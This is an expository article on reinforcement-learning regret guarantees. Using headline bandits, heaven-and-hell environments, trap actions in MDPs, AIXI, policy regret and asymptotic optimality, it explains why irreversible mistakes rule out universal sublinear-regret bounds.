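# Irreversible actions, traps and the limits of regret guarantees

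## Learning agents, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment whose workings it does not initially know. Theorists often judge such an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have collected by following the best course of action for that environment from the start. A regret guarantee is a proof that, in every environment within a stated range, regret stays small relative to the time available.

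Researchers have proved many regret guarantees, but Kosoy (2019) pointed out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most of them either assume that no mistake does permanent damage or score the agent in a way that forgives such damage. In practice, some mistakes do permanent damage. This matters to the learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, which seeks provable guarantees for learning agents.

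### The basic objects

A news site has two headlines, A and B, for the same story. It shows each visitor one of them, and the visitor either clicks (reward 1) or does not (reward 0). Slivkins (2019) uses a similar example in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, and it illustrates most of the vocabulary.

A *history* is the record of actions and observations so far, such as "A, no click; B, click". A *policy* is a rule, possibly randomised, that uses the history to pick the next action, such as showing whichever headline has the higher click rate so far and tossing a coin if they tie. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. For example, A might draw a click with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, regardless of the history.

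These definitions follow *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) and are deliberately broad. An environment's response may depend on the entire past, so a readership that tires of a headline after fifty showings counts as an environment. Rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a narrower kind of environment in which the agent observes a state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot moving through a building, the state is the room it is in and the action is its choice of door. Where the door leads does not depend on how the robot reached the room. The news site is an MDP with a single state. Theorists call such an environment a *bandit*, after the slot machine, and its actions *arms*, which the learner *pulls*.

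Two common parameters set how much of the future counts. A *horizon* T is a fixed number of steps, say 10,000 visitors, after which reward no longer counts. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight on reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a click 100 visitors from now is worth about 0.37 of a click now. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ), here 100 steps.

The learner does not know which environment it is in. The *hypothesis class* is the set of environments it is meant to handle. The class could contain just two environments, one where A's click rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4 and one where the rates are swapped, or it could contain an environment for every possible pair of click rates. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the class before any observations, such as one half on each member of the two-member class. Regret does not depend on a prior, because it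 compares policies within one environment at a time.

### Two ways to measure regret

Some environments are more generous than others, so raw reward is a poor yardstick for a learner. A site that earns 4,000 clicks from 10,000 visitors has done badly if 6,000 were available and perfectly if 4,000 was the most anyone could get. Regret corrects for this by subtraction. For a policy π in an environment μ over T steps, it is

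$$R_T(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

where the supremum picks out the best policy for μ. A site that always shows B has regret 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000 after 10,000 visitors. Dividing by T gives the *normalised regret*, 0.2 in this case, which always lies between 0 and 1. Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than T, that is, when R_T/T goes to 0. Always showing B fails this test, because the ratio stays at 0.2 however long the site runs. Tossing a coin for every visitor also fails, at 0.1.

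The discounted version replaces the plain sum with a fading one and multiplies by 1−γ:

$$\bar R_\gamma(\pi,\mu)=(1-\gamma)\Big(\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big]\Big).$$

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Kosoy defines regret in this form. Always showing B still has a regret of 0.2 at every γ. A single wrong choice on the first visitor has a regret of 0.2 × (1−γ), which is 0.002 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00002 at γ = 0.9999. Letting γ approach 1 has the same effect as letting T grow, because the agent's future gets longer and a one-time loss shrinks in proportion.

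The link between the two is exact enough to prove in a few lines. Take a fixed policy in a bandit, and write d_t for its expected shortfall at step t, so that R_T = d_1 + … + d_T. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}d_t=\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}w_T\,\frac{R_T}{T},\qquad w_T=(1-\gamma)^2\,T\,\gamma^{T-1}.$$

The weights w_T are positive and sum to 1, so normalised discounted regret is a weighted average of the normalised regrets R_T/T at all finite horizons T. As γ approaches 1, the weight shifts from any fixed range of short horizons to longer ones, so if R_T/T goes to 0 as T grows, the average also goes to 0.

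The converse follows from setting γ = 1 − 1/T. Each of the first T steps then has a discount weight of at least 1/e, about 0.37. Shortfalls in a bandit are never negative, so R_T/T is at most e times the normalised discounted regret. So if the normalised discounted regret tends to 0 as γ → 1, R_T is sublinear in T.

Outside bandits the argument needs more care, because the best policy may accept poor reward now for better reward later, so a learner can earn more than it at some individual step. The argument from finite horizons to discounting still works if "equals" is replaced with "at most". The argument from discounting to finite horizons uses the fact that, in a finite MDP, some policy is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. It takes that policy as a fixed comparator and applies a standard theorem relating discounted averages to plain averages.

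It matters that γ moves towards 1. Leike and colleagues give an example with two arms that pay 0 and 1, and a policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The policy makes 20 bad pulls in a million steps, so its regret is tiny and grows only logarithmically. But if γ stays fixed, the policy's expected discounted future reward is at least 1−γ below the optimum at every bad pull, however long it runs. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) studied much more general discount sequences and showed that average reward and discounted future reward agree in the long run if both limits exist.

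### Learnable classes, tuned policies and anytime policies

A hypothesis class is *learnable* if there is a single family of policies, indexed by T or by γ, whose normalised regret goes to 0 in every environment in the class. The rate may differ between environments. Learnability is difficult because the designer must choose the family without knowing the true environment. If the designer could choose a different policy for each environment, every class would be learnable, since the best policy for a known environment has no regret. The class of all two-armed bandits is learnable, but some classes are not, including some with only two environments.

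The phrase "family of policies" allows the designer to use a different policy for each horizon. Such a policy is *tuned*. For example, it may explore for longer when the horizon is 10,000 steps than when it is 1,000. An *anytime* policy is a single rule used for every horizon, and its normalised regret has to go to 0 as the same run continues. Kosoy's algorithm is tuned, since its parameters depend on γ.

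How a small chance of a lasting error affects regret depends on whether the policy is fixed or tuned to the horizon T. Suppose a policy has probability p of settling on a wrong choice for good. If p is the same at every horizon, expected regret grows in proportion to pT, which is linear in T, and the policy fails. A family of policies tuned to the horizon can make p shrink as T grows, so that pT grows more slowly than T, even though each member may still go wrong forever.

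A bandit policy tuned to a fixed horizon can be turned into an anytime policy by running it for a short horizon, then repeatedly restarting it with the horizon doubled. This works in bandits because the arms stay the same, so the policy can always start afresh.

### Two headlines, with numbers

In the earlier example, headline A gets a click with probability 0.6 and headline B with probability 0.4. The simplest sensible policy shows each headline n times, then commits to the one with more clicks for all remaining visitors, tossing a coin if they tie. Each showing of B loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 expected clicks, a one-time loss.

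With n = 1, B gets a click and A does not with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two tie with probability 0.48, and the coin then picks B half the time. The site therefore commits to B with probability 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and its expected regret is 0.2 for the trial plus 0.08 for every visitor after the first two, or about 800 at 10,000 visitors. Regret also grows linearly for any other fixed n, though with a smaller slope, because the chance of an unlucky trial is never zero.

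The remedy is to let n grow with T. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expectation, puts the chance of committing to B at no more than e^(−0.04n). Expected regret is then at most

$$0.2\,n+0.2\,(T-2n)\,e^{-0.04n}.$$

More trials raise the first term and lower the second. At T = 10,000, the bound is about 1,340 with ten trials per headline and about 35 with 150. Choosing n close to 25 ln T reduces the chance of a wrong commitment to 1/T or less, and total regret then grows only like 5 ln T.

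That choice relies on knowing that the gap between the headlines is 0.2, which a learner would not normally know. Slivkins shows how to choose n without knowing the gap. After n trials of each arm, both averages are very likely to lie within r = √(2 ln T / n) of the true rates. If the worse arm comes out ahead, the two rates can then differ by at most 2r, so committing to that arm loses at most 2r per round on average. Regret is therefore at most about n from the trials plus 2rT from the commitment, and the two terms balance when n is roughly T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3). Regret then grows at that rate, which is sublinear, for every pair of click rates. The two choices of n compare as follows for the two headlines.

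| Visitors T | Trials per headline, gap known | Regret per visitor, at most | Trials per headline, gap unknown | Regret per visitor, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 173 | 0.035 | 190 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 231 | 0.0046 | 973 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 346 | 0.00007 | 24,000 | 0.0048 |

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) proved in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that, for two arms with normally distributed rewards, any policy that explores and then commits is suboptimal, even when the gap between the arms' mean rewards is known in advance. The upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB) never commits. It adds to each arm's average reward a margin that shrinks as that arm is tried more often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives UCB's regret over K arms and T pulls as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3)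 for exploring first.

Epsilon-greedy is a simple anytime policy, meaning that it doesn't require the horizon in advance. It picks a random arm with a probability that falls over time and otherwise pulls the arm that looks best. If that probability falls roughly as t^(−1/3), to about one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000, Slivkins's T^(2/3) regret rate holds at every step t.

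All of these policies make mistakes by design, but in this environment the mistakes do no lasting harm. Showing B to a visitor loses 0.2 expected clicks and changes nothing for the next visitor, for whom A still yields 0.6. Even a learner that opened with 1,000 wrong choices would lose 200 expected clicks, and from visitor 1,001 onwards it could do as well as a learner that had never made a mistake.

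## The two-environment argument against a universal guarantee

Suppose instead that the first headline the news site shows has permanent consequences. In one environment, A-good, a site that opens with A wins loyal readers and gets a click from every visitor, including the first. A site that opens with B puts readers off and never gets a click. In the other environment, B-good, the effects of the two headlines are reversed. In both environments, the site's later choices have no effect on clicks.

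In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) used this pair to show that no general-purpose agent can come close to the best possible reward in every environment. He called the two outcomes heaven (reward 1 at every step) and hell (reward 0 at every step).

### The proof

The best policy for A-good opens with A and collects T over T steps. A learner has seen nothing when it makes its first choice, so it opens with A with some probability p, and p is the same in both environments. Its expected reward is pT in A-good and (1−p)T in B-good, which gives

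$$R_T(\pi,\text{A-good})=(1-p)\,T,\qquad R_T(\pi,\text{B-good})=p\,T.$$

The two regrets sum to T for every p, so the larger is at least T/2. Tossing a fair coin attains this bound, with regret T/2 in both environments. Under discounting, the normalised regrets are 1−p and p for every γ.

Tuning the policy to the horizon T, which was enough in the bandit, does not help here. The probability p may depend on T, but p and 1−p cannot both go to 0. At every horizon, at least one environment has normalised regret of 1/2 or more, so at least one of the two has regret that high at infinitely many horizons. The class {A-good, B-good} is therefore not learnable, although each environment is trivial to learn on its own.

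The first visitor's click, or lack of one, is enough to determine with certainty which environment the site is in, so slow learning isn't the problem. In hell, the learner can work out exactly what it should have done, but it has no way to use that knowledge.

The lower bound on worst-case regret rises with the number of headlines. Suppose there are k headlines and k environments, and in environment i, headline i leads to heaven and every other headline leads to hell. A learner that opens with headline i with probability p_i has regret (1−p_i)T in environment i. The probabilities sum to 1, so the regrets sum to (k−1)T, and at least one of them is (1−1/k)T or more, which is 0.9T with ten headlines.

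Kosoy gives a version in which the danger recurs. The agent starts in state s₁ and collects reward 1 as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and gets 0 forever. A second environment swaps a and b. An agent that knows nothing still faces the whole risk at its first action, but if it chooses correctly, it must keep avoiding the fatal action.

Policies that keep exploring fail to do this. Suppose the good action is a, and an epsilon-greedy agent explores with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. Even if it takes b only when exploring, it has about a 2% chance of still being in s₁ after ten steps, and a chance of less than one in a million after a hundred. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

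### Waiting before the risky choice

To let a careful agent avoid gambling on its first move, we can give the site a safe headline, S, which half of all visitors click and which has no lasting effect. There is also an untested headline, U. Showing U once leads to reward 1 forever in the environment U-good and reward 0 forever in U-bad.

Suppose the site shows S for t steps and then tests U. In U-good, the best policy tests at once and earns T. The site earns t/2 + (T−t), so its regret is t/2. In U-bad, the best policy never tests and earns T/2. The site earns t/2, so its regret is (T−t)/2. A site that never tests has regret T/2 in U-good and 0 in U-bad. With 10,000 visitors, the regrets are:

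| Safe steps before testing U | Regret in U-good | Regret in U-bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 4,950 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Never tests | 5,000 | 0 |

Each row sums to T/2, so the larger of the two regrets is at least T/4. Randomising the time of the test does not improve this bound. Visitors respond to S in the same way in both environments, so the test time has the same distribution in both, and the expected regrets still sum to T/2.

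The size of the regret depends on the safe action's reward. If S gives s instead of 1/2, the regrets are (1−s)t in U-good and s(T−t) in U-bad. Testing after sT steps minimizes the larger of the two by making both equal to s(1−s)T, which is 0.25T at s = 1/2 and about 0.01T at s = 0.99. Caution loses little when the safe action's reward is close to the maximum, but the regret is still linear in T for every s strictly between 0 and 1.

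Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the same dilemma in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*: an unexplored action might lead to paradise, so the agent cannot ignore it, but it might also lead to disaster, so the agent cannot risk trying it.

### The four premises

The argument rests on four premises, and sublinear regret becomes possible if any one of them is dropped far enough.

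**Both environments belong to the class.** Without B-good, the policy "open with A" has no regret. Ruling out B-good takes prior knowledge, and Kosoy argues that nothing can be done about traps without such knowledge. She considers this a modest requirement because people already have the relevant knowledge for any task that a person can do, although getting it into the algorithm is hard.

The agent also needs the right kind of knowledge. Plaut and colleagues describe earlier work in which the agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe, and other work in which it knows one fully safe policy and periodically returns to its starting point. Knowing a safe policy isn't enough without those resets. Headline S gives the site a known safe policy, but the site's worst-case regret is still T/4. Assigning a low prior probability to B-good isn't enough either, because it lowers the average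 loss without changing the regret in B-good.

**Nothing distinguishes the environments before the choice.** Suppose the learner does see some evidence first. Let D be the total variation distance between what it sees in A-good and what it sees in B-good, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any one event. The learner's probability of opening with A can then differ by at most D between the environments, so

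$$R_T(\pi,\text{A-good})+R_T(\pi,\text{B-good})\ \ge\ (1-D)\,T.$$

With no evidence, D is 0 and the original bound applies. A single clue that is right 90% of the time gives D = 0.8. Following it gives an expected regret of 0.1T in each environment, which is better than 0.5T but still linear in T.

To get sublinear regret, the learner must be able to gather more evidence as the horizon grows. Suppose it can delay the choice, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step, and each step gives it an independent clue that is right with probability 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over n clues is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.02n). Waiting about 50 ln T steps keeps the regret below about 50 ln T + 1, or roughly 460 at T = 10,000. The site could also wait by showing the safe headline S, but it learned nothing about U by doing so.

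The argument depends on the loss being permanent. If hell lasts only 100 steps and the reward is 1 afterwards, opening with A loses at most 100 in total reward in either environment, so the normalised regret vanishes as T grows.

Hutter gives an example that shows how much regret depends on whether the agent can try again. Exactly one of N actions is correct and gives a reward of 1 each time, while the others give 0 and do no harm. An agent that tries the actions one after another makes at most N−1 mistakes. This bound can be large, since there are 2^n actions if each is described by a string of n bits, but it doesn't grow with the length of the run. In the k-headline version of heaven and hell, the agent faces the same uncertainty over which action is good, but its worst-case regret is nearly T because it gets only one try.

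Even if hell always ends, a uniform bound can be impossible when there is no limit on how long hell lasts. Suppose a class contains such a pair for every duration L. An agent that always opens with A has regret at most L in each member, so the class is learnable. But at any given horizon T, the pairs with L ≥ T are indistinguishable from the original pair, so any agent's worst regret across the class is at least T/2. Therefore no bound on normalised regret that holds for the whole class goes to 0.

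Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret in very general environments by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, and they call that assumption unavoidable.

Regret compares the agent with a policy that starts at step 1 and is chosen with knowledge of the true environment. If one policy had to serve for both environments, it could do no better than a coin toss in the worse of them. If the comparison instead started from the agent's present situation, an agent in hell would have no regret, because every action there gives a reward of 0.

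### Traps in a finite MDP

Hell is an extreme case. Most irreversible mistakes leave an agent with something, and many recoverable ones are expensive, so a definition has to separate lasting damage from large damage. Kosoy does this for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Write r(s) for the reward in state s. The value of a state, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, is the most an agent can get from there,

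$$V(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r(s_n)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and the value of an action a in state s is the most it can get after taking a,

$$Q(s,a,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',\gamma)\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. As γ approaches 1, these values tend to limits V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s,a). An action is safe in s if it has the highest Q⁰ of all the actions available there, and a *trap action* if its Q⁰ is lower.

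In Kosoy's two-state example, action a keeps the agent in s₁ and has value 1 at every γ. Action b has value 1−γ, because the agent collects one last reward and then nothing. This value tends to 0 as γ → 1, so b is a trap action. If we add an action c that leads to 100 steps of zero reward and then back to s₁, it loses about 0.63 compared with a at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999 and nothing in the limit. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps would have little reason to treat c much more lightly than b, although only b is a trap.

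In an ordinary bandit, no action is a trap action. Suppose headline A has a click rate of 0.6 and headline B has 0.4. Showing B to one visitor and A to everyone after has value 0.4(1−γ) + 0.6γ, which tends to 0.6 as γ tends to 1, the same as showing A from the start. But an action that is harmless 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise leads to hell has a limiting value of 0.999, so it is a trap action if an alternative has limiting value 1. If every available action carried the same risk, none would be a trap action, because a trap action must have a lower limiting value than some available alternative.

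This definition extends the proof beyond heaven and hell. Take two finite MDPs with the same starting state and the same actions, and suppose that every action in that state is a trap action in at least one of them. Let δ be the smallest loss in limiting value from a trap action in that state, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the learner's first action is a trap action in the two MDPs. The first action has the same distribution in both MDPs, and every action is a trap in at least one, so q₁ + q₂ is at least 1. The normalised regrets therefore sum to at least δ in the limit, and the pair is not learnable.

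But avoiding trap actions does not guarantee low regret. Headline S is safe in both U-good and U-bad, because after showing it the site can still do everything it could before. A site that always shows S never takes a trap action, but its regret in U-good is T/2.

### All computable environments, and AIXI

A hypothesis class broad enough for a fully general agent cannot easily exclude pairs like these, even if they seem artificial. The natural candidate is the class of all computable environments, those for which some program can compute the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. This class contains both A-good and B-good. The program for A-good reads the first action, then outputs 1 forever if it was A and 0 forever if it was not. The program for B-good does the same with B in place of A. Any class that contains an unlearnable pair is unlearnable,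 because a guarantee for the class must hold for every environment in it, including that pair.

Hutter designed AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, for this class. AIXI gives every program that could be its environment a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the program's length, and discards the programs inconsistent with its history. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining weights. Its first action is therefore fixed before it has seen anything. In the computable environment where that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven, AIXI's regret is T.

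Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use that environment to show how much AIXI's performance depends on the choice of weights. They construct other weights that still cover every computable environment, but under which AIXI's average score is close to 0 and the best possible score is close to 1.

A trial period would not protect an agent either. Leike and Hutter build an environment that plays back any chosen finite sequence of observations and rewards, then sends the agent to heaven if it takes one particular action and to hell if it takes any other. It is computable because the program only has to store a finite list. However uneventful the first thousand steps have been, the class contains environments that match everything the agent has seen but differ in which action leads to heaven at step 1,001. These environments need only finitely many states,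 some hidden from the agent, so restricting the class to small programs of this kind would not remove the problem.

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) concludes that sublinear regret is impossible in general environments, and leaves open what a good optimality criterion would be for agents there.

The pair defeats every policy, so the argument does not count against AIXI in particular. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy uses a similar pair to show that AIXI satisfies no regret bound over the computable environments, and she attributes this to how such guarantees are usually defined. She adds that traps are especially hard to exclude when the environment contains other agents, because other agents remember. An action that makes an enemy may be irreversible even if the agent can undo all its other effects.

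### A bandit in which a wrong pull does lasting damage

Sato and Ito (2025), in *Influential Bandits*, give an example closer to ordinary applications. In their model, pulling one arm changes the future losses of all the arms. For example, showing someone a horror film may make them less interested in another, and a comedy in between may restore their interest. An unknown matrix gives the size of each effect. The comparator is the best sequence of pulls from the start, as in the heaven-or-hell proof.

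Their lower bound uses two arms and no noise. Arm 1 starts with a loss of 1/2 and arm 2 with a loss of 1/8. Each pull of arm 1 adds 1 to its own loss and 1/2 to arm 2's. Each pull of arm 2 adds 1/2 to arm 1's loss and 1/4 to its own. Pulling arm 2 throughout gives a total loss of T²/8, which is the best possible. A learner that pulls arm 1 once, at the start, can do no better than switch to arm 2 for good. Its total is then

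$$\frac{T^2}{8}+\frac{T}{4}+\frac18 .$$

The single wrong pull raises the good arm's loss by 1/2 at every later step, and the learner cannot offset this increase afterwards. The first pull cannot depend on the matrix, because the learner has not yet observed it.

Sato and Ito state that a single instance defeats every algorithm. This is slightly too strong, because an algorithm that happens to pull arm 2 first does perfectly well on that instance. Their proof supports the weaker claim that every algorithm has a bad instance, because an algorithm that pulls arm 2 first does badly when the labels of the two arms are swapped. An algorithm that randomises its first pull has expected regret of at least about T/8 under one of the two labellings.

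The regret is linear, but the failure is much milder than in heaven and hell. Losses in this model can grow with every pull, so the lowest possible total loss grows as T². At T = 10,000 that total is 12.5 million, and the wrong first pull adds about 2,500, or 0.02%. If the losses were rescaled to stay between 0 and 1, the extra loss from that pull would no longer grow with T. For this reason, Sato and Ito aim for regret that grows more slowly than T² and treat linear regret as about the best a learner can achieve.

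The standard bandit method does not achieve even that. The lower-confidence-bound rule, which is UCB adapted to losses, has regret of at least order T²/log²T on another noiseless two-arm instance. In this instance, pulling the better arm raises the losses of both arms, but the learner sees only the loss of the arm it pulled. Its estimate of the worse arm's loss becomes outdated and too low, so it keeps returning to that arm. The excess loss is about half the square of the number of wrong pulls, because each wrong pull also increases the loss from later ones.

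Sato and Ito's own algorithm allows for losses that may have changed since the learner last observed them. Its regret over K arms is at most of order KT log T, provided that the noise is bounded and no pull changes any loss by more than 1. In the proof, they warn against comparing each pull with the best pull available at that moment. This would give a better bound, of order KT, but it would overlook the effect of the learner's earlier pulls, which may already have raised the losses of every arm.

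## Performance standards that forgive past errors

Learning theorists often compare each choice with the best choice available at that moment, which is the comparison Sato and Ito warned against. They can prove positive results with this standard even in environments with traps, because it compares a learner that has ruined its own prospects only with policies that start from the same situation.

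### External regret and policy regret

In *prediction with expert advice*, a learner hears recommendations from several experts before each action and tries to do nearly as well as the best expert. The simplest expert recommends the same action every time. Theorists usually count losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the news site's loss is 1 when a visitor doesn't click. They call the environment an *adversary* and write f_t(x₁, …, x_t) for the loss at step t after actions x₁ to x_t.

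*External regret* scores each expert on the history that the learner produced. If the learner's actions are X₁, X₂, …, its external regret against the best constant action y is

$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big].$$

*Policy regret* scores each expert on the history that the expert would have produced:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_y\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

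External regret and policy regret are equal in an ordinary bandit, because the loss depends only on the current action. In a trap they are very different. Suppose the site is in A-good and opens with B, so that it loses every visitor and its total loss is T. Under external regret, the expert "always A" has a loss of 0 for the first visitor and 1 for each later visitor, because the history already contains the opening B. The expert's total loss is T−1, so the site's external regret is 1. If the site had followed the expert from the start, it would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is T.

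*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) introduced policy regret because external regret describes a situation that could never arise. In that situation, the adversary reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly plays another.

They also proved that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Let y be the action, out of k, that the learner is most likely to play first. Their adversary assigns every action a loss of 0 at the first step. At every later step, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the learner played y first, and 0 otherwise. The expected policy regret is then at least (T−1)/k, but external regret is 0 because all actions have the same loss at every step. The bound is lower than the (1−1/k)T of the k-headline example because only one first action leads to later losses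 here, compared with all but one in that example.

A learner can even keep its external regret low by doing harm. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that finds an action after which the adversary always assigns a loss of 1 to every action on the next step, and then repeats that action. The learner and its competitors all suffer the maximum loss, so its regret stays low.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders even without a trap. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, the regrets against the best constant action are:

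| Learner | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Always defects | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |

In the cooperator's history, the opponent always cooperates, so defecting seems to offer 1 per round. But a learner that defected would soon face an opponent that defects too. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) therefore treats external regret as meaningful when the adversary ignores the learner's past actions, but as having no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts to them.

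### Environments that forget

Arora and colleagues recover sublinear policy regret by limiting the adversary's memory. An adversary has memory m if each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, as does an environment in which switching actions adds to the learner's loss.

Their method takes an ordinary bandit algorithm and makes it repeat each action it chooses for a block of τ steps, with τ larger than m. The algorithm then receives only the average loss over the block. After the first m steps of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the remaining losses are those the learner would have had if it had always played that action. If the original algorithm has external regret R(J) over J rounds, the new one has policy regret at most

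$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce the influence of earlier actions but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. For EXP3, a standard algorithm whose external regret over J decisions grows as √J, balancing these two effects gives blocks of about T^(1/3) steps and policy regret of order (m+1)T^(2/3).

With two actions and m = 1, the bound is about 43,000 over a million steps, or 0.043 per step. With m = 100, it exceeds the trivial bound of T until T is about ten million. The result doesn't apply to heaven and hell, because an adversary that remembers the first action forever has no finite m.

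de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had already studied experts whose actions change what happens later. In a follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, they argue that such environments need a subtler definition of an expert's value, and they give a method that does as well in the long run as the best available expert. As Arora and colleagues describe the condition behind this analysis, the learner must be able to estimate the true value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough, starting at any point in the game.

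Tit-for-tat meets this condition because, whatever has happened before, cooperating for 100 rounds yields at least 59.4, an average of 0.594 against the true 0.6. A-good does not meet it, because "Always A" is worth 1 per visitor from the start, but a site that has opened with B will measure 0 however often it repeats A.

*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* contains an environment that is even harsher on learners that explore. There are two actions, and the learner has no loss as long as it repeats its first choice, whichever that is. Once it has tried both, both give a loss of 1 from then on, so the learner cannot compare the experts without permanently making both worse.

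### Scoring from the current state

Some regret bounds divide a run into episodes of H steps. In each episode, they compare the learner with the best policy for those H steps from the state where the episode began. This is fair if a physical reset returns the agent to the same state every time. Without a reset, the starting state depends on what the learner did in earlier episodes, and the comparison doesn't penalize the learner for having reached a bad one.

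Suppose the site has 10,000 visitors in episodes of 100, and opens with B in A-good. If every episode brings fresh readers, the site loses 100 clicks, opens with A from then on, and gets 9,900 clicks. If the readers stay the same, it gets none. Its episodic regret is 100 in both cases.

Under episodic regret, caution can also count as an error. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while another gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards. The best policy for a single episode takes the second action on the last step. A learner that always takes the safe action therefore has a regret of 0.1 per episode.

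Sham Kakade's *sample complexity of exploration* counts steps instead of lost reward. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) defines it as the number of steps at which the learner's current policy is worse than the best policy by more than ε, measured from the current state. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* (probably approximately correct in MDPs) if, with probability at least 1−δ, this count stays below a polynomial in the number of states and actions, the effective horizon, 1/ε and a term for δ. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) requires the bound to hold for every finite MDP of the given size and from every starting state, so it covers MDPs with traps.

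Suppose the agent's policy in Kosoy's two-state example is to play the safe action a for some time and then the fatal action b. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the last 229 steps up to and including b count as suboptimal, because the discounted loss from b exceeds ε. No later step adds to the count, because all policies are equally good in the trap.

*Asymptotic optimality* is a condition on the limit alone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy π *strongly* asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment μ in the class,

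$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0.$$

Here h_{<t} is the history π itself has produced before step t, V^π is the normalised discounted reward π will collect from step t on, and V* is the most any policy could collect from there. A policy is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap between V* and V^π, averaged over time, goes to 0. The earlier bandit policy, which pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

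Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent in hell counts as optimal by either standard, and they suspect that this is unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments that don't allow recovery. In the class {A-good, B-good}, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, because nothing the agent does after the first step makes any difference. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves its result for arbitrary finite classes, so the result covers this class even though it is not learnable. Asymptotic optimality yields sublinear regret only under a further condition that lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

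The standard is hard to meet in larger classes of environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". But another computable environment matches everything the policy will ever see, and gives a reward of 1 forever after a long enough run of "down". The policy never tries a run that long, so it never discovers the higher reward.

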